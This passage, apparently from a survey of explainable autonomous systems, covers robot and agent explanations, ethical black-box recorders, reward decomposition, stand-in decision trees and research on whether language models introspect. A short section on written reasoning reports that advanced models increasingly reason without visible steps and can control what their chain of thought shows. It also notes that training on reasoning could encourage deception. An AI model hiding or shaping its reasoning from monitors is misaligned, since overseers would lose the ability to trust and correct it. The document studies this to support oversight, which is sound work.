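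Their algorithm therefore collects the conditions of all the plans above the current one, then looks ahead for the next action that will change one of those conditions. In the kitchen, the algorithm finds that the door is closed and that the robot is on its way to open it. The participants read descriptions and rated explanations written for the survey, so the scores measure which explanations people like. Nobody has yet tested the algorithm's own explanations on users.

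Winikoff tested explanations that software had generated from a tree, although he put them into English by hand. He showed 104 people a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Surprisingly, in two of the six situations, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read a full one. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Contrastive explanations were not significantly better than none.

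Shortening an explanation can also remove useful information. In one situation, the contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, and participants preferred the full version. If someone has a different alternative in mind from the one the software uses for comparison, the shortened explanation may omit the reason they need.

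### How many reasons, and in how much detail

Explaining an underwater vehicle's behaviour to an operator on the surface is harder than explaining the coffee agent's, which has access to all of its reasons. The connection to the vehicle is slow and unreliable, and the software that gives the explanation may not have the data to tell which reason applies. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) studied what to tell the operator in that situation in *Explainable Autonomy*.

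The software uses a cause tree built from an expert's spoken explanations of what the vehicle was doing in videos of missions. When an operator asks a question, the software compares the tree with the mission data so far and rates each possible reason as high (above 80%), medium or low (below 40%) confidence. In one exchange, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The software answers that it might be surfacing for a GPS fix before a survey or moving to a safe depth, both with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, after more data has arrived, the software gives the GPS fix with high confidence.

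The participants were 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, in three groups of seven. All of them watched videos of the same three situations, but the explanations differed:

| Explanations | Example | Average rating for understanding (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| All possible reasons, in detail | A GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or a move to the safe depth of 5 metres | 5.31 |
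| Only the likeliest reason, in detail | A GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 5.00 |
| All possible reasons, briefly | A GPS fix, or a move to the safe depth | 5.86 |

After each video, participants rated how much the explanations had helped them understand how the vehicles work and what they were doing. The group given several brief reasons gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups. It also gave the highest ratings for whether the explanations were worth reading. Trust was highest among people given every reason in detail, at 77%, compared with 72% for several brief reasons and 68% for a single reason. The differences on these last two measures were not statistically significant.

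Explanations that gave a single reason did badly partly because, in one video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's two questions. People who had seen both possible reasons were prepared for the change, but to the others the system seemed inconsistent. By the third video, however, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so the disadvantage may not last.

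The study is small, and its analysis pooled three sets of ratings from each person, so it provides less independent evidence than the number of ratings suggests. Participants rated their own understanding rather than being tested on it. They were also experts, who could fill in the details themselves. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of song recommendations, in which people without special training did best when given every reason in full detail.

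The study supports giving experts several short reasons when the software is unsure which one is right, but not in general. The underwater vehicle's reasons were alternatives, joined by "or", whereas both reasons at the roadworks applied, joined by "and". A plain list hides this difference, so the wording has to make it clear.

The tree in this study contains an expert's interpretation of the vehicle's behaviour and isn't based on the vehicle's code, so the method works with any control software, including learned software. It also means that "high confidence" describes how well a reason fits the mission data. The vehicle may have acted for another reason that fits equally well.

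### What to record at the time

An execution record can show which reason the software acted on only if the system writes the right things into it at the moment of the decision. For BDI agents, Koeman and colleagues list the events to log:

- the creation and selection of each intention
- each plan whose conditions held, and the one the agent selected
- each action, with the intention that it served
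- each change to the agent's beliefs and goals

The software logs only changes to the agent's state, because saving the full state at every step would slow the agent down considerably, and the changes are enough to reconstruct any earlier state. To explain an action, the software finds the most recent time the agent selected a plan containing that action. It then finds the belief that satisfied the plan's condition and the event that made the agent look for a plan. It stops there by default, since the chain can go back to the start of the program, but the user can ask for more.

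Agents often work on several tasks in turns, so the most recent event in the log may belong to a different task from the one being explained. A robot that is clearing rubble and also watching its battery could cite its low charge as the reason it lifted a brick. Koeman and colleagues prevent this by giving every intention a number and following only the events that carry the number of the intention being explained. They tried their prototype on software that guides an unmanned aircraft around oil rigs. The software's developers thought the explanations would be useful to its operators, but there has been no formal evaluation.

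Accident investigators need records too. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, propose that every robot have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. Sensor data alone would show only what the robot could have known. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that an investigator who has the sequence of states in the robot's ethical reasoning before an accident can discover exactly why it made a wrong decision.

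Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. Its records can include motor commands and the resulting positions, sensor readings, camera images, what the user said and how the robot replied. Another field holds the robot's decision, with a code for the action and space for a reason. In their example, the record shows a small wheeled robot turning left, raised readings from two of its infrared sensors, and the reason "obstacle detected". A robot could answer a simple why-question almost directly from that record.

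However, the decision field is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft and contain no decisions. The suggested timing is also rather coarse for explanations, with motor and short-range sensor data recorded every two seconds and images every ten seconds or less often. If the system misclassifies a person in the camera image as an object for one second, the record may show nothing unusual. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. One of the draft's examples has 400 records, which would cover only about 11 minutes at the suggested rates. A builder who wants to answer why-questions should make the decision field compulsory and save the inputs with each decision, whatever the regular timing.

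The recorder's two uses also conflict. Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. A robot that reads its own recorder to answer "Why did you do that?" breaks this rule, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Keeping a second copy of the log for explanations would probably solve the problem. Investigators still need witnesses, even with a good recorder. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers investigated a staged accident by interviewing the people involved and comparing their accounts with the recorded data.

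Several robot projects from late 2026 are stricter about where each log entry comes from. In *LogLook* (2026), a language model plans a robot arm's movements and writes its own notes, but the surrounding system logs every command and the gripper's position just afterwards. If the motion planner rejects a command, the log contains "NOT EXECUTED", so the model can't later treat the command as done. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a log that labels each entry as a reading from the robot, an observation from the camera or an inference. These labels let a robot separate what it measured ("the gripper closed completely") from what it concluded ("the block slipped out").

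*VABAR* (2026), a benchmark for robots, separates the true state of the scene, the sensor data, the system's estimate from that data, the action, any physical contact and the resulting event. Comparing neighbouring entries shows where a failure began. If the sensor data was good but the estimate was wrong, the fault is in the software that interprets the data. If the estimate was right and the gripper still missed, the fault is in the movement. A robot in somebody's home could log everything except the true state, which is available only to a privileged observer.

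### When the model and the machine disagree

An explanation built from a model is true of the machine only where the model and the machine agree. A car can correctly say "I may not turn while another car has a higher priority" using the junction automaton alone. To say "I waited because another car had a higher priority", it also needs a record that the other car's message arrived and that the controller acted on it.

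Engineers can test whether the model agrees with the machine by feeding the recorded inputs into the model and comparing its actions with the ones the machine took. A difference means that either the model or the record is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations in the record and two different rules can lead to the same action.

Unforeseen events are the easiest failure to detect when nothing in the model fits the observed action. The software searches for a path to that action, finds none, and should then report that it has no explanation. An unforeseen event is dangerous when it coincides with a familiar one. If a car brakes because of an unanticipated fault and there is a red light ahead, the software will find the red light in the tree and give it as the explanation. Only a record of what triggered the brakes would reveal the mistake.

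Robots can explain some unexpected situations well if the explanation comes from the right component. *HEXAR* (2026) describes a robot with separate explainers for modules such as planning and navigation. The test cases included obstacles that blocked the robot's way and a charging cable that stopped it from driving. The explanations were accurate in 93% of cases, against 67% and 66% for two simpler designs. Three of the authors scored the explanations, but they didn't know which design had produced each one.

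A model becomes outdated when engineers change the software without updating the model. Automatically extracting the model again after each update prevents this. But explaining past behaviour requires the model of the software version that was running at the time, so the system should keep old models and record the software version in each log entry.

Smart homes show why old versions of a system's rules matter. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) distinguishes three situations that confuse users: a different rule fired from the one they expected, no rule fired, or an error occurred. When no rule fired, usually a condition wasn't met, but somebody may have deleted the expected rule. The software would then explain why some other rule didn't fire, because it picks the rule the user most likely expected from those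 that still exist. The paper leaves deleted rules to future work. A history of changes to the rules would reveal the deletion.

Their software also passes the finished explanation to a language model, with instructions to correct the grammar and keep the meaning. This is convenient, but the model can make a correct reason incorrect. Fixed templates are the better choice for safety-critical messages. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used them because their customers in the military and the energy industry wanted predictable wording.

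The hardest mistake to notice is naming the wrong cause when several conditions were true but only one led to the action, because every candidate passes a check against the facts. The system can at least detect such cases by counting how many of the true conditions could have led to the action. If there is more than one, it has to look up which rule fired. At the roadworks, both scenarios requested the refusal, so the answer should include both. A driver who hears only about the oncoming car will expect to go as soon as it has passed. If the motorway car's log doesn't include the rule that fired, the car should say, "There was a jam ahead and the tank was low. I have no record of which one made me turn off."

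## Explaining a learned system: stand-in models and self-reports

A system that has learned its behaviour usually has no rules to read. Its policy, which selects an action in each situation, is a neural network with up to billions of numerical weights, none of which is labelled "jam" or "low tank". The execution record still shows the system's inputs and actions, but not why the inputs led to those actions. Engineers can build the policy so that part of each decision stays readable, or train a simpler model to imitate it. If the system contains a language model, they can also ask it for an explanation.

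### A value with named parts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. It then picks the action with the highest value. Each value is a single number, so comparing them shows which action ranks highest but not why.

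Designers often add up the reward from several parts anyway, such as journey time and comfort. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate, so the program learns one value for each part c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the car on the motorway learned its policy this way and has to choose between leaving and staying. The values in this made-up example are negative because they represent penalties.

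| Part | Leave | Stay | Advantage of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time | −20 | −45 | +25 |
| Risk of running out of fuel | −2 | −10 | +8 |
| Comfort | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Accident risk | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | −39 | −62 | +23 |

The car leaves because −39 is better than −62. For a short explanation, the software can look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages add up to 10. The advantage in journey time, 25, outweighs them on its own, but the advantage in fuel, 8, does not. The car can therefore say, "I left to save time, which outweighs a bumpier and slightly riskier road."

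The numbers also help identify the deciding factor when there is a jam ahead and the tank is low. Leaving would still beat staying by 15 points without its fuel advantage, but would lose by 2 without its time advantage, so time was decisive and fuel wasn't. This arithmetic applies only to that one decision and doesn't predict what would happen on a clear road, because clearing the jam could also change the accident risk.

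The parts have to share one assumption about what the car will do next. If the program learned each part separately, the time value would assume that the car will always drive as fast as possible from now on, and the comfort value that it will always drive as gently as possible. The car can't do both. The program therefore moves each part towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*)

where r_c is the reward it has just received for that part, γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight, s′ is the next situation, and a* is the action with the highest *total* value there.

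An explanation built from these numbers describes the trade-off faithfully, because the software used them to choose. It doesn't show why the network gave staying a time penalty of 45. The reason could be the reported jam or an unrelated pattern in the traffic data. The names can also mislead. If the designers measured "accident risk" only by how often the car brakes hard, a passenger will take the phrase to mean more than it does. An engineer can also estimate such parts for a finished policy, but the policy never used those estimates to choose, so they would only describe its behavior.

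### Imitating the policy with a decision tree

A stand-in model is a simple, readable model that engineers train to imitate an unreadable one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combine one with a language model. Their main test takes place in a simulated building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. The method has three steps:

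1. Imitate the policy. Software trains a decision tree on situations and the actions the agent took in them. The tree's own mistakes would lead it into situations the agent seldom reaches, so the software adds those to the training data, with the action the agent would take there, and trains the tree again.
2. Take the path. For the current situation, the software follows the tree from the top to an action and keeps the tests it passed on the way.
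3. Phrase it. Templates turn the path into text. A language model receives this text with the action, a description of the building and a few examples, and writes the explanation.

For instance, the engineer moves east while some rubble is visible, and every test on the path checks only whether a room is unexplored. The language model can infer that the engineer is exploring first and leaving the rubble for later.

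Zhang and colleagues used agents with hand-written strategies so that they would know the right answers. "Search" agents explore every room before doing anything else, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents walk a set route and ignore everything. GPT-4 wrote explanations from the decision path, from samples of raw behaviour (situations and actions), or from neither. A human expert then checked the explanations, 20 for each Search and Rescue case. The table shows how often the explanations named the right strategy.

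| Strategy and situation | Decision path | Raw behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, ambiguous move | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, ambiguous move | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

An ambiguous move fits both Search and Rescue. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue mission was trying to rescue people. As a result, 70% of its explanations for Rescue agents were correct even with no behaviour data, but none were correct for Search agents. The explanations were equally plausible for both, but were correct only when the agent did what one would expect.

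The path was less useful for identifying the exact destination. Path-based explanations identified the right room only 25% of the time when a Search agent was heading for a distant one, and 70% of the time when the goal was one step away. For goals one step away, explanations based on raw behaviour were right 95% of the time, and those that used neither the path nor raw behaviour were right 90% of the time.

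Language models also invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. GPT-4 did this far less often when given the path than when given raw behaviour data or no behaviour data. It sometimes invented more facts with raw behaviour data than with none, apparently because it answered more cautiously when it had little information.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, before and after reading an explanation. Path-based explanations led to significantly better predictions than explanations from raw behaviour, a plain template version of the path, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher, although the main text and appendix give these figures for different comparisons. A human expert's explanations did not lead to significantly better predictions than the path-based ones.

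When the participants compared explanations directly, however, they didn't significantly prefer the path-based ones to those from raw behaviour. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. The participants also couldn't reliably spot invented facts. A builder has to keep false statements out of the explanation, because users probably won't catch them.

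### Why matching actions do not prove matching reasons

The usual check on a stand-in model is how often it picks the same action as the original. The earlier example of the car and its wipers shows why a high score isn't enough. A tree that predicts slow driving whenever it rains matches the car in 900 of the 1,000 logged minutes, and one that predicts slow driving whenever the wipers are on matches it in 884.

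Those scores are very close, but the second tree's explanation, "I slowed down because the wipers were on", is false, since the wipers don't affect the speed. The trees' predictions differ in only 20 minutes, when the wipers were off in the rain or on in dry weather. If the log doesn't include the weather, training will produce the wiper tree, and engineers won't be able to detect the mistake from the score. They can find it by switching the wipers on in dry weather and seeing whether the car slows down.

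If a tree matched the policy in every possible situation, including ones that never occurred, we could use it to answer every "what if" question about the policy's actions correctly. But the tree could still compute those actions differently, just as one program can test whether a number is even by dividing it by two and another by looking at the last digit. An engineer who wants to know which part of the network to repair would therefore need more than the tree.

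In the rescue experiment, GPT-4 often predicted the Fixed agents' next move without identifying the reason for it. From raw behaviour, it predicted the move correctly 65% of the time, because it detected that the agents moved north and south, but it identified their strategy in only 5% of cases and the purpose of the move in none. Given the path instead, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the next move in only 40%, because the path contains only the tests that matter for the current action.

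Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect how the agent actually decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and point out that people explain the behaviour of pets in the same way. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to stay out of a robot's way, but not for an accident investigator. The test was also fairly easy for a tree, because the agents followed simple rules. Trees need structured inputs such as "room 4 is unexplored", so they can't work directly from camera images.

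A stand-in model should therefore come with its rate of agreement with the learned system in situations like the current one. An overall rate of 98% is of little use if most of the disagreements occur in emergencies.

### Asking the system itself

Many newer agents use a language model to choose their actions, and the model can answer "Why did you do that?" in fluent sentences. This self-report may come from the process that produced the action, or it may be a guess based on explanations in the model's training data. If it is a guess, another model could have written it just as well.

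An accurate self-report isn't enough to show that a system introspects. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The patient can correctly report the fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for a strict definition, under which a system introspects only if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation.

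According to the *privileged access hypothesis*, a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses. To test it, researchers choose a fact about a model that they can measure independently. They ask the model about that fact, give another model the same information and question, and compare the answers.

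### Models without special training

Most results for models not trained to explain themselves are negative. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and neither judgment was better than chance.

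Grammar allows a more precise test, because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. Its real preference between two sentences is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly it favours one answer, which gives ΔMeta. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task. But the correlation between their answers and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and a model's answers matched a near-identical model's probabilities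 about as well as its own. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result.

Some experiments seemed to show that models have access to their own internal activity. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier given only the input did as well or better. When the labels were based on internal activity but unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

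Another test concerned whether a model relies on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. The models had to predict which of three groups a case belonged to, based on their internal activity. They were right in 42% to 54% of cases, while classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right in 48% to 57%.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model detects an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did, with few false alarms. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the task can't be solved from the input alone. However, the model might detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model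 that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result, but they often also reported the obsession prompt as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test the version Lindsey used because they had no access to it.

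### What training adds

The results are better when researchers train a model to explain itself. In an early example, *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without writing the answer out. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about it did. This is a limited form of self-explanation, because a model could work out its answer internally and read off the second character without any information about *why* it would give that answer. Song and colleagues add that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were.

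Li and colleagues went further and trained models to answer questions about causes. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, it had to predict how its output would change if researchers replaced part of its internal activity. The researchers could check both kinds of answer by making the change. The table shows how often each model was completely right about Qwen3-8B.

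| Change to Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replace internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The difference between the two trained models supports privileged access. The untrained model's results suggest caution in relying on an ordinary model's account of its reasons. In only 8.6% of cases, it reported that its answer would change without the hint, although this was true in roughly half.

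In a third task, models described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. Two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1, the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and a Llama model about nine times larger scored 74.1. Being similar to the explained model seems to matter more here than being the same model, as Song, Mahowald and Hu would expect. A builder may therefore be able to use a close relative of the system to write the explanations. Technically, Li and colleagues did this too, because they trained a copy to explain the original model.

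A system that explains itself raises a further problem: training it to explain can also change how it behaves, so it might learn to describe its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier answers. Their training objective has two parts:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

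The second part penalises drift from the model's earlier behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, but some drift remained. Suppose the earlier model chose A with a hint and B without it, and the trained model chooses B either way. The training data still contains the explanation "my answer would change". The trained model will repeat that explanation if it has only memorised the training explanations, but it will report that nothing would change if its explanation depends on its current behaviour.

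When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals of requests from users with different roles. Without the penalty on drift, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's internal activity and measured the effect on its answers and its explanations. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, which suggests that the answer and the explanation came to share much of the same computation.

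Another series of experiments concerns how much weight a model gives to different considerations, which is closer to an ordinary "why" question. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chooses between flats. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, for attributes such as ceiling height and natural light. The character always picks the option with the higher score:

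score = Σᵢ wᵢ × (value of attribute i)

Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices per character, without ever showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was actually using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The model couldn't look back at its choices, and it couldn't guess the weights using common sense because they were random.

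The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before any training on the characters, it was 0.10 and −0.01. After the researchers trained the models on correct self-reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences the models already had also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The best result for people in a comparable task is about 0.80.

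These are good results, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a single stated weight can be far from the actual one. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the matching preferences without any introspection when asked.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models to examine what happened inside them. A version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters was trained on the choices only, not on self-reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its self-reports matched its choices poorly, at 0.25. By step 3,000, its choices had reached 0.92 and its self-reports 0.83. How well a system does its job is still a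 poor guide to how well it explains itself. Smaller models learned the choices almost as well but never became good at reporting them, and two had negative self-report scores.

Their evidence suggests that good reports depend on which of the network's successive layers hold the preferences. In the faithful model, the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts that produce the report could presumably use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers. Its self-reports became markedly more faithful than when they trained all 40.

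They then compared 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, one with faithful self-reports and one without. For each model, they measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. An engineer could use this measure to get some evidence about a self-report without knowing the right answer. The method is still a proof of concept on one narrow task, and a difference between group averages doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on a single model.

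### Two readings of the evidence

On the optimistic reading, models can gain real access to their own workings through training. Trained models explain themselves better than unrelated models explain them, and their explanations change when their behaviour changes. In the best cases, the explanation uses some of the same internal mechanisms as the decision. Most of the negative results come from models that were not trained to explain themselves.

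Sceptics can accept all of these numbers and still doubt that the models introspect, because closely related models sometimes do just as well, the input often reveals the answer, and a model may have learned a description of itself along with the behaviour. Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues require *second-order computation*, which means that the model represents its own states internally and uses that representation to produce the report. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be very reliable without meeting that condition. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence to show that models introspect, but they don't rule it out.

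The second-order condition probably matters less to someone building a self-explaining system than to a philosopher. A fuel gauge has no representation of its own states, but drivers rely on it because the needle depends on the fuel. A self-report is likewise useful if it depends on the process it describes. The training studies provide decent evidence of this dependence for narrow questions that engineers can check, such as "Would you have answered differently without the hint?" They provide much less for open questions such as "Why did you leave the motorway?" Most of the models involved are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

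A sensible approach is to train and test the system on questions that engineers can answer by re-running it, and to report how often it answered each kind correctly. Engineers should repeat the test after every update. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that explanations often adapt to new behaviour by themselves, but in the refusal task they failed to in more than a third of the cases that mattered.

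### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an agent's log, this text looks like an execution record that includes reasons. One advantage over an explanation given afterwards is that the text can influence what the model does, because the model writes it before the decision and then uses it as input.

The text can still leave out what mattered most. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, on which Li and colleagues based their hint task, found that models failed to mention a hint in their written reasoning even when it had determined the answer. Suppose the car's planner writes, "Traffic report shows a jam, fuel is at 12%, take the exit." The log shows that the planner wrote about both facts before it chose the exit, but not which of them made the difference, or whether something else did.

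Plunkett and colleagues note that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could encourage deception. They hope that training on separate self-reports will make the written reasoning more faithful without that risk, but haven't tested this.

The record is also becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If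 that continues, better models will tend to write down less of their reasoning.

A decision may therefore be complex even when the chain of thought is short, and it may depend on reasons that the chain leaves out. As in *LogLook*, the surrounding software should also log what the agent does. The UK institute still considers visible reasoning worth having, because other methods can't yet fully replace it.

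### Wording the answer

The same event needs different wording depending on where the explanation comes from. The percentages in these examples are invented.

| Source | What the car may say | What it may not conclude from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value with named parts | "Leaving scored higher, mainly because of journey time." | That there is a jam, or that a jam is why the time score was low |
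| Stand-in model | "I usually leave when the reported queue is longer than 2 km. This rule matches 94% of my decisions in similar traffic." | That the queue caused this particular decision |
| Self-report without testing | "The language model gave the jam as its reason." | That the jam was the reason |
| Self-report tested on this kind of question | "Without the jam report I would probably have stayed. My answers to such questions were right in 83% of tests." | That its answers to other kinds of question are equally reliable |
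| Written reasoning | "Before I took the exit, my planner wrote that there was a jam." | That the jam decided the matter, or that nothing else did |

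## Explaining from a model of the environment

A passenger who hears that the car left the motorway because of a jam may next ask what caused the jam or how long it will last. Those answers have to come from the environment model. For the motorway, it might contain:

- Objects and their states: a queue starts at the next junction and is 3 km long, and the exit is open.
- Causal relations: an accident blocks a lane, and a blocked lane causes a queue in heavy traffic.
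- Assumptions about other agents: most drivers will stay on the motorway, so the queue will still be there in ten minutes.

Software explains the queue by starting from the queue's state, following the causal relations backwards, and keeping the possible causes for which it has evidence. It answers a "what if" question by changing a state and following the relations forwards.

Many robots have much less information about their environment. Most of the representations that Marfil and colleagues review describe the steps of a task and include objects and places only as details of those steps. For example, one robot has a graph of the steps for collecting a trolley, in which it finds the trolley, drives up to it, and then either picks it up or asks a person to load it. The robot can use that graph to explain what it will do next, but not why the trolley has moved.

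Even a detailed environment model contains only estimates. The car can look up what its software inferred about the road, but it has no other access to the road.

### What the detector reported and what was there

Suppose a car's detector reports 95% of the people who are present, and raises a false alarm 2% of the time when nobody is there. On this road, a person is present 1% of the time. In 10,000 moments of driving, we would expect these results:

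| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Nobody present | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are for real people. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

P(person | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

The car should probably brake anyway, because hitting someone is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. If the execution record shows that the alarm triggered the brakes, "I braked because my detector reported a person" is safe to say. "I braked because a person was there" would be wrong about two times in three.

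The result depends on the place as well as the detector. Outside a school where someone is present 20% of the time, the same alarm would be right 92% of the time. A car that reports only its detector's 95% would give the passengers in both places the same impression.

A second alarm helps only if its errors are independent of the first. If they are, the probability that someone is on the quiet road rises from 0.32 to 0.96. But if a shadow triggered the first alarm, it will probably trigger the next one too, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second could produce 30 false alarms in one second. Software that treated those alarms as independent would put the probability that someone was there close to 1. An alarm from a different type of sensor is usually better evidence, because a shadow that causes a false alarm from a camera doesn't affect radar.

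The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but not proof, that nobody was there. On the quiet road, a person is present in about one in 1,900 of the moments without an alarm, so that conclusion is usually correct. It is no longer reliable after a collision, because the collision makes it much more likely that a person was present but missed.

### Following a graph of causes

Some systems store their causal knowledge in a graph written by experts. *Towards a State Explanation Framework in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schreiberhuber et al., 2024) tests this approach in a garage for electric cars, with eight charging stations and a battery that can supply power at busy times. If the garage draws too much power from the grid, the operator wants to know why.

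As Akbari and Drechsler describe it, the software answers in four steps:

1. It detects events in the sensor readings, such as a rise in power, and converts them into states, such as "overloaded".
2. It looks up the experts' general rules about which types of state can cause which others.
3. It searches the recorded states for particular cases that fit those rules. It keeps a case only if the timing is right and the system's layout allows one state to affect the other.
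4. It starts from the overload and follows these links back to the possible root causes.

The third step uses general knowledge to explain what happened on a particular afternoon. The software might have a rule that a charging station can overload the garage, but it names station 4 as the cause only if that station's demand rose at the right time.

The same approach could help customers. *Semantics-Enabled System Transparency* (Schreiberhuber, 2024) describes a driver whose car is charging slowly because the system has cut the power to protect the local transformer. Without an explanation, the driver would assume the station was faulty and might not come back.

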